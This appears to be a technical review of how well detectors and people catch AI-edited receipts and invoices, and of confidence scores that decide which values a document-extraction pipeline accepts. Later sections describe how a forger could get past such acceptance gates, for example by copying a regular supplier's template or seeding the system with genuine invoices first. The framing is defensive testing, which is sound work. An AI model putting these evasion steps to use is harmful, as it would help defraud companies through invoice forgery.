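Each detector gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be altered. Zhao and colleagues found that detectors could have a pixel-level AUROC of 0.76 or more and still have an F1 near zero at the usual threshold of 0.5. For example, if the altered digits on a receipt score about 0.3 and everything else scores about 0.1, the detector ranks the pixels perfectly but marks none of them as altered, because no score reaches 0.5.

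The remedy may require fairly little data. Choosing a new threshold using only ten images of the relevant kind recovered 39% to 55% of the F1 that representative detectors were losing. The loss is measured against an ideal in which every image has its own best threshold. Nobody could know those thresholds in advance, so full recovery was never possible.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often detectors flag genuine documents as forged, which is a large gap for a finance department. Zhao and colleagues postponed the question of whether a detector can tell a forged document from a genuine one. Their pixel scores leave out genuine documents, so they cover only 35 of the 218 test receipts from *Find it again*. One of the eight datasets, a set of fictional identity cards, includes text that AI models replaced, although Zhao and colleagues describe all eight as older than generative AI editing.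 None of the eight represents current tools.

### AIForge-Doc

*AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 4,061 real receipts and forms in which an AI image editor had changed one number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made about 90% of the edits, and Ideogram v2 Edit made the rest. The changed area was typically 0.9% of the image.

The test used 812 forgeries and the 812 genuine originals. These are the results for whole images:

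| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, built for photographs | 0.751 | 73.1% |
| DocTamper, trained on edited documents | 0.563 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether any number was altered | 0.509 | 53.5% |

Because half of the images were genuine, TruFor's accuracy means its false alarm and miss rates averaged 27%. This figure is optimistic, because Wu and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best result on the test images. DocTamper's developers had reported an AUROC of 0.98 on their own test set. GPT-4o's result is indistinguishable from guessing, but this is weak evidence about current VLMs because the version tested dates from November 2024.

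Many of the edits in the benchmark change something other than amounts, despite what its title suggests. Of the 1,696 English receipts from one source, 931 have a changed telephone number and 457 a changed number in an address. Adding up the other figures on the page can't reveal a changed telephone number. Where the editor changed a total, the new figure didn't have to match the item prices, so simple arithmetic could have exposed some of the forgeries that the detectors missed.

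Wu and colleagues also compared every forgery with its original by eye and discarded the ones with garbled or blank text. This quality control makes the test harder than a random sample of AI edits would be, but it doesn't measure whether people can spot the forgeries.

TruFor's developers reported an AUROC of 0.96 on a set of manipulated photographs, compared with 0.751 in Wu and colleagues' test. The newer test used documents instead of photographs and AI edits instead of older kinds of edits. Wu and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

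### The same generators on photographs and documents

An experiment by Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, comes closer to separating them. They collected 545 photographs of documents and 545 photographs of other things, then used the same AI models with the same settings to produce a synthetic version of each image. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the genuine images in each group. These are the shares of synthetic images that the detectors then caught:

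| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% |

The four detectors that work at all on photographs do worse on documents. DRCT and Effort do slightly better on documents, but Effort catches about as many synthetic documents as flagging 5% of images at random would. Synthetic documents therefore seem harder to detect than synthetic photographs, even when the same generator made both.

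Fu and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, AIGDoc, with 27,000 synthetic images from 13 generation methods. Some are whole documents drawn from a description, and others are real documents in which an AI editor changed an amount, a date or a key term. Half of the images in each test are genuine, so guessing gives 50%. The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2%. A detector that the team trained on photographs of documents averaged 85.3%, but the average hides large differences:

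| Test images | PROBE | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 81.8% | 97.3% |
| Digital documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Photographed documents edited with Google's Nano-Banana-2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Digital documents edited with Nano-Banana-2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |

The rows for digital documents matter most for invoices, which usually start as files rather than photographs. An accuracy of 39.1% is worse than guessing and means that PROBE flagged a larger share of the genuine documents than of the edited ones. The gap must be about 22 percentage points, so PROBE flagged at least 22% of the genuine documents. PROBE was trained mainly on camera images, and it may treat the clean background of a digital page as a sign of AI.

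### Why documents are hard for these detectors

Forgeries on documents can be as small as one changed digit, much smaller than the edits some detectors are tuned to find, such as a person pasted into a landscape. In the datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, altered pixels make up 0.27% to 4.17% of the image, compared with 10% to 30% in the usual collections of edited photographs.

Shrinking the image makes this worse. Two of the 14 detectors in *DocForge-Bench* reduce every image to 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves a 2 mm digit on an A4 page about three pixels high. Another, IML-ViT, examines only the top left 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and about 79% of the forged pixels on the identity cards lay outside that area. On an A4 invoice scanned at 300 dots per inch, that area covers less than a third of the page's height and would miss an IBAN at the bottom.

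Blank areas can also make synthetic documents harder to detect. Many detectors score an image using a crop from its centre, which on an invoice may be mostly white. Fu and colleagues compared the centre crop's score with the highest score among 25 crops of the same image and found a larger gap for documents than for photographs. DDA caught 63.1% of synthetic crops full of text but only 44.6% of crops with no text, with a 5% false alarm rate in both cases.

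The right threshold also depends on how much text an area contains. To keep false alarms at 5%, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 on blank areas and 0.214 on dense text. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would flag too many blank areas and too few dense ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of fault on pixels. A buyer who installs a detector with its default setting won't notice the fault until false alarms appear.

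Detectors built for older edits look for inconsistent compression and duplicated patches. AI editors generate new pixels to match their surroundings, so they may leave neither trace. This probably explains why DocTamper's score fell from 0.98 to 0.563, though the new test also used different documents.

Detectors can fail on forgeries made by hand, too. Dhouib and colleagues point out that most training forgeries come from programs that follow fixed rules and often cut through characters or mix fonts. A model trained on these learns to detect clumsy forgeries. The team generated more careful forgeries from the same source documents and trained five models on each kind. Models trained on the careful forgeries did consistently better on other datasets. The only collections the team considers realistic, *Find it again* and RTM, which was made by expert editors, together contain fewer than 4,000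 altered documents.

### What people notice

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs and 30 people recruited online on a set of 1,235 receipt images, some generated entirely by GPT-4o and others real ones from existing datasets. The people saw a bigger visual difference between real and generated receipts than any of the models did, yet they were worse at deciding which receipts were fake. Noticing that a receipt looks odd is evidently a different skill from judging whether it is forged, since a crumpled, badly printed receipt from a real shop can look odd too.

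Documents altered by a newer image model may not even look different from genuine ones. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a study with more than 3,000 documents altered by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, in which people identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, about what guessing would give if half of the documents were genuine.

Neither group checked documents for a living. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had worked as loan processors or underwriters. The team used 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, all belonging to one consenting person. AI agents turned these into 134 forged PDFs for three fictitious applicants by replacing the name, address and identifying numbers, but left every amount, date and balance unchanged.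 Each reviewer checked one applicant's files without being told that anyone had altered them.

Of the 132 judgements returned, 115 were "Clear", 15 were "Suspicious" and two were "Insufficient information". Ren and colleagues then checked whether each stated concern matched a real edit, and found a match in 14 of the 132 cases (10.6%). All 14 involved contradictory numbers, such as two versions of an account number in the same statement. The agents had introduced these contradictions by accident, and the team knowingly left them in.

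| Contradiction in the file's identifying numbers | Judgements | With a correct concern |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only with another file | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Nobody identified an edit by its appearance. Reviewers said some savings statements looked cropped or had uneven backgrounds, but the bank's originals look the same. They also suspected three other files because of genuine features, such as an account that really was empty. Counting every "Suspicious" as a success would have given the reviewers credit for these.

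The 10.6% is a poor estimate of how often a lender would catch such files. Only three reviewers took part, each with a different set of files, and the same contradiction often appeared in several files. They earned 25 or 30 dollars for 42 to 47 documents, a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows about four minutes per document at most. A lender might also have phoned the bank. Since every file was a forgery, the study has no false alarm rate, and a reviewer who marked everything "Suspicious" would have looked vigilant. I would keep the finding that the successful reviewers compared numbers, while the unsuccessful complaints were about the documents' appearance.

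Simiao Ren is an author of *DocForge-Bench*, *AIForge-Doc*, *GPT4o-Receipt* and the loan study, and works for Scam AI, which sells detectors for forged documents. The company benefits if existing detectors and human reviewers look unreliable. The results still count as evidence, and some come with public data that others can check, but four studies from one group are weaker evidence than four from separate groups. The team behind AIGDoc has members at Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, and none at Scam AI. Its results also suggest that existing detectors are unreliable, but they can't confirm the other studies' results on people.

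### 5,425 flagged receipts

Suppose a company receives 100,000 receipts a year and 0.5% of them are forged. It buys a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and flags 5% of genuine receipts. On a test set that is half forged, the detector would be right 92.5% of the time, while the best detector in the AIGDoc tests averaged 85.3%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 450 | 50 | 500 |
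| Genuine | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 flagged receipts are forged, or about 8%. The other 92% belong to employees who did nothing wrong. In general, if π is the share of receipts that are forged, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching more forgeries would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 500 forgeries, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 31%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.45%.

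Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how the results are used. At five minutes per receipt, a clerk would need 452 hours to check them all, or about an hour for each forgery found. That could be worthwhile for large invoices but not for small expenses such as coffee. Rejecting the claims or accusing the employees without a further check would be indefensible.

A detector can look much better than this on a test set with a larger share of forgeries. In *Find it again*, 16.5% of the receipts are forged, so about 78% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The 0.5% forgery rate is an assumption, and a company that doesn't know its own rate should repeat the calculation with several values. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

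### Provenance marks

A detector looks for signs that a document is false, while a *provenance mark* is something the issuer adds to a genuine document to show where it came from.

The strictest check is a digital signature. The supplier's software calculates a code from the exact contents of the file and a secret key, and the buyer's software checks the code with a matching public key. If someone changes one digit of the IBAN, the check fails. Better image generators don't weaken the check, because it doesn't depend on how the document looks. However, a valid signature from an unknown key proves very little, because a criminal can sign his own invoice. The buyer has to know in advance which key belongs to the supplier.

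A digital signature is tied to the file, not to the image it displays. If an employee prints a signed receipt and photographs it, the photo has no signature, even though nobody has done anything dishonest. An invisible watermark, which slightly changes the pixels, is more likely to survive printing and photographing.

*VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that identifies an image's source and shows which parts have since changed. If the image has not undergone lossy processing such as JPEG compression, the software can also remove the watermark and restore the original exactly. On 100 pairs of images from AIForge-Doc, it located the edits with an F1 of 0.955, compared with 0.434 for TruFor on the benchmark's full test set. After JPEG compression, its F1 was 0.319 or less. Email programs and expense apps routinely compress photos, so a receipt could lose this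 protection before it reaches the finance department.

Some AI image generators mark their output. Such a mark can be good evidence that a receipt came from an AI model, but its absence is little evidence that the receipt is genuine, because other generators add no mark and ordinary handling can remove one. A missing signature is also little evidence of forgery. Most suppliers don't sign their invoices, so a buyer who rejected every unsigned one would reject almost all of them.

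Marks such as signatures also detect only some kinds of false document. A supplier's signature lets the buyer detect an altered invoice, and also an invented one if the buyer knows that the supplier always signs. But an invoice sent twice has a valid signature both times, and a supplier can validly sign a bill for goods it never shipped. To detect these, the buyer has to compare the invoices with its own records.

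When a pipeline checks signatures, the tester should send it the example invoice in at least four versions: correctly signed, changed after signing, unsigned, and signed by a different company. Software that only checks whether a signature is valid will accept the last one.

### Building a forgery test set

A forgery test set needs genuine documents as much as forged ones, because a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score on a set with only forgeries. It is not always clear whether a dataset includes genuine documents. *ForensicHub* (2025), a benchmark for several kinds of fake image, says the widely used DocTamper dataset has no clean images, while Dhouib and colleagues count 30,000 in it.

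The matched control for each forgery is its original, saved with the same software. If the tester saves the forgeries as JPEG files and leaves the originals as PNG, the detector can score 100% by recognising the file format. Fu and colleagues saved all the generated images in their controlled experiment at the same JPEG quality to avoid this kind of shortcut. For the example invoice, a tester could prepare three versions:

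| Version | Treatment | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Saved with the same settings as the others | Not flagged |
| Harmless edit | Same software, but the change is a cropped margin or a "received" stamp | Not flagged |
| Forgery | Same software, different IBAN | Flagged |

Testing a detector on harmless edits shows whether it responds to forgery or to any editing. Offices stamp, crop and annotate documents every day, so a detector that flags these edits will be useless no matter how many forgeries it catches.

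All versions of a document, like other near-duplicates, should go on the same side of the split between development and test data. The tester should also hold out whole generators. A random split puts images from every generator on both sides, so it measures how well the detector recognises edits by generators already in its development data. Fu and colleagues trained a detector on images reconstructed by part of one older generator, and its accuracy on photographed documents ranged from 99.5% for some editors to 60.6% for Nano-Banana-2. An average over generators hides such differences, which matter because a forger can choose the tool. In *AIForge-Doc*, TruFor's AUROC was 0.778 on Gemini's edits and 0.521 on Ideogram's, although only 85 of the test images came from Ideogram. At least one held-out generator should be newer than the detector. Scam AI's second version of AIForge-Doc, with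 3,066 forgeries by GPT-Image-2, could be used to test detectors trained before it appeared.

Forgeries made by people in ordinary photo editors need a separate group, because a detector trained only on AI edits may miss them. Test records should show which field each forgery changes, since a detector that catches altered telephone numbers may still miss an altered IBAN. They should also show whether the sums on the page still agree. Forgeries that still add up test the detector better, because validation software may stop an invoice whose total contradicts its line items without any image analysis.

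The number of genuine documents in the test should depend on the false alarm rate that the company can tolerate. In the earlier example, half of the alarms would be correct at a false alarm rate of 0.45%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that level, a tester needs to run about 660 genuine receipts without a false alarm. These should include faded, crumpled and badly photographed receipts, in roughly the proportions that employees submit, since those are the most likely to look suspicious.

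Tests of the whole pipeline should include reused documents and false transactions. The tester can submit one receipt twice as the same file, then as a new photo of the same paper, and then under another employee's name. An image detector should pass all of them, because each shows a genuine receipt. If the pipeline pays more than once, it needs a check against earlier claims, which retraining the detector would not provide.

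## Confidence scores and the choice to abstain

A wrong value does little harm if the system passes it to a person instead of accepting it. Declining to return or accept a value is called *abstention*. A model can abstain by returning null, but models often guess instead. Many pipelines therefore give each field a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely the value is to be right. The pipeline accepts values that score above a threshold and sends the rest for review.

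Such a score concerns only faithfulness, so a forged total that the model copies correctly deserves a high one.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the values are right:

P(correct | score = p) = p

Of all the fields that score 0.9, for example, 90% should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting fields into bins by score and comparing each bin's accuracy with its average score:

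ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − average score_m|

Here n_m is the number of fields in bin *m* and N is the total. Suppose 100 fields score about 0.95 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 score about 0.55 and 50 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10. The *Brier score*, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one.

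A calibrated score can still be useless. If 54% of the values in a set are right, a program that gives every field a score of 0.54 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a right value from a wrong one. To choose a threshold *t*, a buyer needs two other quantities:

coverage(t) = P(score ≥ t)

selective risk(t) = P(wrong | score ≥ t)

Here are invented results for 1,000 fields:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
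|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 10% | 5% |

Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but Lonkar points out that it doesn't always reduce selective risk. In this example, five of the 12 errors above 0.90 also score above 0.99, so the strictest threshold does no better than the loosest. An attacker would look for errors with very high scores.

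A low risk also means little if the system accepts almost nothing. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives each extracted value one confidence score and gives another to the location a second model found for it on the page. In one test on unfamiliar forms, the location scores had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, the best of any test in the paper. But only 1.9% of the locations were right, so nearly all the scores were low, and the system would have accepted about 1% of the fields.

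### Why a wrong value can score highly

The simplest confidence scores come from the extraction model itself. A developer can ask it to state its confidence, read the probabilities it assigned to each piece of its output, or run it several times and count how often the answers agree. All three methods can miss a *systematic error*, one that the model makes every time in the same circumstances.

Jin and colleagues give an example from a broadcaster's order confirmation. Gemini returned 08/06/2020 as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 0.995, but the issue date was 07/21/2020. Gemini had accurately copied a legible date from the wrong place on the page, where it showed the day someone had printed the document.

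A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it may have little connection with how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B by changing parts of the written reasoning that came before the score. The model's confidence in its visual reading barely changed in about 64–73% of cases, and in 70–79% after training meant to improve calibration.

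Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write the characters it extracted, not whether they belong in the field. A wrong date can get a probability near 1 if it is clearly printed. Averaging the token probabilities also hides doubt about a single character. Suppose a model reads a 22-character IBAN one character at a time, with a probability of 0.999 for 21 of them and 0.5 for the other. The geometric mean is 0.968, although the full IBAN is about as likely to be wrong as right.

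Repeated sampling can reveal errors that vary from run to run. But if the model wrongly picks the print date 98% of the time, all five samples will show that date in about 90% of tests. Jin and colleagues found that agreement among five samples was no better overall than a single stated confidence at separating right values from wrong ones, and it needed five times as many calls.

### The OCBC system

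In September 2026, Jin and colleagues at OCBC described a system that computes its own confidence score for each value a VLM extracts. It first searches the page for the value with OCR. If OCR finds no match, the VLM may have misread or invented the value, and if it finds several, the right one may be uncertain. The system then calculates 34 features in three groups, called channels.

The *perception* channel measures how easy the text was to read. Its 11 features include the sharpness and contrast of the image around the value, the height of the characters, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, the difference between the VLM's value and the OCR text, and the VLM's stated confidence.

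The *layout* channel measures whether the value is where that field normally appears. It looks for the nearest word to the left on the same line, or failing that, the nearest word above, and treats it as the label. The position of the value is then

z = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label

If the gross total is 120 mm to the right of a label 3 mm high, it is 40 label heights away, and this stays the same when the page is copied at half size. The system then searches past documents for the 50 most similar pages, comparing only which squares of a 32 by 32 grid contain text. The field's positions on those pages show where to expect it on this one. When there are no similar pages, the system uses the field's typical position across all documents. This channel gave the misplaced print date a low probability because issue dates seldom appear in a footer.

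The *validation* channel applies format, checksum and arithmetic rules. It also checks whether a second VLM from another company returns the same value. If the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score instead of automatically sending the field to a person.

The team trained a set of small decision trees on extractions it had marked right or wrong. The trees combine the features into one probability, and the system accepts the value if that probability reaches a threshold λ. The team chose λ with a statistical method called Learn-Then-Test to keep selective risk below a target.

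The tests used real invoices (DocILE), synthetic invoices (FATURA) and advertising orders (VRDU), with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the VLMs. The models' own signals had AUROCs of 0.54–0.74, compared with 0.90–0.99 for the combined score. The table shows the share of fields that the system could accept at three limits on the error rate. The ranges cover the two VLMs.

| Dataset | Score | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
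|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | Stated confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.6% | 0.6–12.2% |
| DocILE | OCBC score with both models | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| FATURA | Stated confidence | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–7.0% | 0.4–18.1% |
| FATURA | OCBC score with both models | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| VRDU | Stated confidence | 0.1–1.5% | 0.1–2.9% | 0.2–10.4% |
| VRDU | OCBC score with both models | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

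At the 10% target, the system accepted 49–72% of fields, compared with 0.1–7.0% for stated confidence and 0.4% or less for agreement among samples.

The DocILE results are better than they look, because only 52–54% of the extracted values were correct. With so few correct values, even a perfect confidence score would allow only about 60% of Gemini's values to be accepted at the 10% error target. The OCBC score, using Gemini alone, allowed 42.6%. At the 5% target the limit is about 57%, but the OCBC score allowed only 21.4%, so quite a few wrong values must have had high scores.

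### Does either target suit payments?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 fields like DocILE's through the system with both models. At the 5% error target, the system accepts 2,810 fields, of which up to about 140 can be wrong. At the 10% target, it accepts 4,940, of which up to 494 can be wrong. Either error rate would be too high for bank account numbers or totals.

Lonkar gives a rule for deciding when review is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that a value is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that an error remains after the review. Accepting the value costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

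q < 1 − r − c/L

A single confidence threshold for all fields will be too loose for some or too strict for others, because some errors cost more than others. Suppose a wrong IBAN would send the example invoice's 1,440.00 to a stranger and the company would lose all of it. If a review costs 2.00 and one in 1,000 reviewed values is still wrong, the company should accept the IBAN without review only if it is at least 99.76% likely to be right. If an error in the payment terms costs only 20.00, the threshold for that field falls to 89.9%.

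The limit in this rule applies to each value, while the OCBC target applies to the average. Among 1,000 accepted fields, 900 could have an error rate of 1% and the other 100 an error rate of 41%. The total of 50 errors would meet the 5% target, but nobody should accept the 100 with the higher rate without checking them.

Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee as specific to each field type but report combined results for each dataset, so it is unclear how many of the accepted values were totals. They tested no bank account fields. They note that their data contained no identifiers with checksums, so the part of the system that would matter most for an IBAN was not tested.

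A stricter target would also need more data. The DocILE test had about 5,100 extracted fields, of which roughly 1,430 were accepted at the 5% target. Even with no errors among those, the test could only have shown that the error rate was below about 0.2%, or one IBAN in 500.

An invoice can skip review only if all its fields pass, so accepting a whole invoice is harder than accepting a single field. If 28.1% of fields pass and every invoice has the same number of fields, at most 28.1% of invoices can skip review. The share reaches that maximum only if the fields on each invoice all pass or all fail. If each invoice had eight fields that passed independently, only about four invoices in 100,000 would skip review. The true figure is somewhere in between.

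### The Hunter and the Mapper

*Beyond Logprobs*, a June 2026 paper by Kumar of the software company Perfios, describes a similar system. It gives the same model, GPT-4o, two contrasting prompts instead of using a second model. The *Hunter* prompt asks for each field in turn, such as the supplier's tax number. The *Mapper* prompt asks the model to scan the whole document and list the most noticeable values that could belong to the target fields.

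The prompts should lead to different mistakes. The model tends to invent a value for a missing field under the Hunter prompt, because there is a slot to fill, and to overlook small print under the Mapper prompt. If the Hunter run returns a tax number and the Mapper run returns none, the number may be invented. But both runs can make the same systematic error. For example, a prominent print date could mislead both.

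The system combines this comparison with token probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness and the distance between the places on the page that the two runs relied on. A classifier turns these 40 features into a score. These are AUROCs on 267 fields from DocILE invoices:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
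| Classifier with detailed token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier with OCR features | 0.896 |
| Classifier with everything except the Mapper | 0.911 |
| Full system | 0.928 |

The detailed token probabilities, which include the lowest one and several measures of spread, did much better than the average alone, partly because a classifier had learned how to weigh them. The Mapper's contribution is small, and with only about 71 wrong values in the test, it could be mostly luck.

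Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of the fields, but his other numbers make this impossible. Only about 196 of the 267 values were correct, and 80% of 267 is 214, so accuracy could not exceed 92% even if the system accepted every correct value first. His abstract gives the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which could be true of a smaller group. A buyer who relied on the claim about 80% of fields would expect fewer than one error per 100 accepted fields but would get at least eight.

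The full system ranked values well but had an ECE of 0.199. Adjusting the scores on a separate set of labelled fields reduced this to 0.034 and hardly changed the ranking. On receipts from another dataset, the original classifier reached an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining. Its ECE there fell from 0.237 to 0.025 after another adjustment. Kumar calls this zero-shot, but the adjustment used labelled receipts from the new dataset, so a company would have to label some of its own documents first.

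### Signals from inside the model

When a VLM reads a page, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, before the model outputs any text. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whether these numbers could be used to detect answers that were likely to be wrong. They trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, on each layer's hidden states, using answers marked for correctness. The system abstained when most of the five best probes predicted an error.

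The measure was *abstention accuracy*, the share of cases in which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The team tested two open models on questions about text in images and videos, including some documents but no invoice schemas. The probes averaged 0.750 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.722 for the best alternative, and 0.727 on Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.714. Yao and colleagues report a larger overall gain of 7.6%, apparently because no single alternative was best on both models. Telling the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain worked badly because they seldom did so, although nearly all the answers they withheld would have been wrong.

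The best probes were usually in the middle layers, which may explain why the final output gives less warning. Probes trained on one collection of pictures also worked, averaging 0.825, when the team covered text with white boxes, added noise, or asked about text that wasn't there.

The probes transferred less well to other datasets. Qwen's probes scored 0.763 on the set of charts, maps and web pages used to train them, but averaged 0.537 on the other three sets. Training on a more varied collection raised that average to 0.668.

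Harikrishnan and colleagues found the same weakness in document extraction. They used Gemini 3 Flash to extract values, then gave the page and the values to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model whose hidden states they could read. On document types used in training, including DocILE invoices, hidden states and image features raised the AUROC for values from 0.730 to 0.914. With the same features, the AUROC fell to 0.543 on share-ownership notices and 0.795 on registration forms.

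The probes recovered after the team added about 120 labelled fields from the new type of form. The AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one of the two sets of forms and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. Labelling that many fields is a modest amount of work for a company adding a new document type, but the company can't do it in advance for a type that arrives without warning.

### What Learn-Then-Test guarantees

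A company could choose the lowest threshold that gave an error rate below 5% on some labelled fields. But if it tries many thresholds, one may look good by luck. Learn-Then-Test, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deals with this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. It guarantees that

P(risk at the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the target error rate and δ is the chance of choosing a bad threshold. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, a company that repeated the procedure many times with fresh calibration data would choose a threshold with a true risk above 5% at most one time in ten. Jin and colleagues give no value for δ, so their guarantee is incomplete.

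For each threshold, the method starts by supposing that the true error rate is at least 5%. It then calculates the *p-value*, the chance of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly 5%. For *n* accepted fields with *k* errors, this is the probability that a binomial variable with *n* trials and an error rate of 5% is no greater than *k*. Here is an invented calibration set:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
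|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 0.065 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 0.214 |

The company starts with the strictest threshold and moves down until a p-value exceeds δ, which is 0.10. It can use a threshold of 0.90 but not 0.80. The observed rate at 0.80 is below 5%, but a sample of 400 fields with a true rate of 5% would show a rate this low 21% of the time. The company has to fix the order before looking at the results. Dividing δ by four would let it test the thresholds in any order, but each p-value would then have to be 0.025 or less, and no threshold would pass.

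The guarantee is *distribution-free*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that it holds for any data distribution and any model, however poor. A poor score only makes the company accept fewer fields. But the calibration documents and live documents must come from the same distribution.

The calibration documents and future documents should at least be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the documents is equally likely. If someone mixed the calibration invoices with next month's, each invoice would be equally likely to have come from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the calibration cases are also independent. Fields on the same invoice are not independent, so a binomial test that counts each field separately may make the threshold look safer than it is.

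### How an attack breaks the guarantee

An attacker's invoices are not exchangeable with the calibration set, because the attacker chooses them after the company has set the threshold. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 ordinary fields, of which 50 are wrong, so it meets the 5% target exactly. If an attacker then gets 50 more wrong values accepted, 100 of the 1,050 accepted fields are wrong, or 9.5%.

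The guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to the documents that arrive. With a stricter target, each successful attack raises the error rate by a larger proportion. If only one of the 1,000 ordinary fields were wrong, a single successful attack would double the error rate.

Forgeries can lower selective risk even as they cause losses. If the attacker sends 50 forged totals and the system extracts them all faithfully, the company pays 50 false invoices, but the extracted totals count as correct. Selective risk therefore falls from 5% to 4.8% (50 errors in 1,050 accepted values).

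Jin and colleagues discuss a milder change in the data, a template the system has not seen before. They accept that the layout channel adds little in this case. They reply that banks mostly receive the same templates repeatedly, and that the system sends a truly new one to a person instead of wrongly approving it. The system becomes familiar with the new template after a few more documents.

For ordinary mail, a new layout should usually lower the confidence score, because the number of similar past pages was the strongest influence on the score in all three datasets. But the system has no rule that sends every new template to review, and the other features can still push the score above the threshold. The team reports no separate error rate for new templates. *VERDICT*'s poor scores on unfamiliar forms are a reason to measure that rate, although the two systems use different features.

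The reply is much weaker against an attacker, who can copy a regular supplier's template. Because the search compares only where text appears, the copy would count as familiar even with a different IBAN. An attacker could also first send a few small, genuine invoices in his own template. Once these were in the index, the check meant to protect the company from unfamiliar documents would treat his later invoices as familiar.

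### Testing the acceptance gate

In an ordinary robustness test, the tester looks for inputs that make the model return a wrong value. To test the gate, the rule that accepts or declines a value, the tester must find wrong values that the gate accepts. If the model misreads a total but scores it 0.2, and the gate declines it, the gate has worked correctly.

It is easiest to start with an existing labelled test set. The tester sorts the wrong values by score and examines the highest ones. Jin and colleagues describe four confident errors that they caught with their score, including the print date, a sender's name in place of the customer's, and a person's name in place of a company's. In all four, the second VLM gave the right answer. Errors on which both models agree are more dangerous, so the tester should list them separately.

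The next step is to make new errors that leave the warning signals quiet. The table gives some options for the OCBC design.

| Reassuring signal | Change to the example invoice | Possible wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp text, confirmed by OCR | Print last month's balance in large type | The old balance as the amount due |
| Usual position | Put the print date where the issue date normally is | The print date |
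| Familiar layout | Make the change in a regular supplier's template | Any of the others |
| Two models agree | Label the net amount simply "Total" | 1,200.00 as the gross total |

An honest-looking invoice could lead to an error that triggers none of these signals. Suppose a regular supplier gives a 5% discount on the example invoice. The page shows 1,440.00 in the usual place and, on the line below, 1,368.00 as the amount to pay. If both models return 1,440.00 as the amount due, the buyer pays 72.00 too much, even though the models agree, the text is sharp, the position is normal, and the figure is consistent with the net and the tax.

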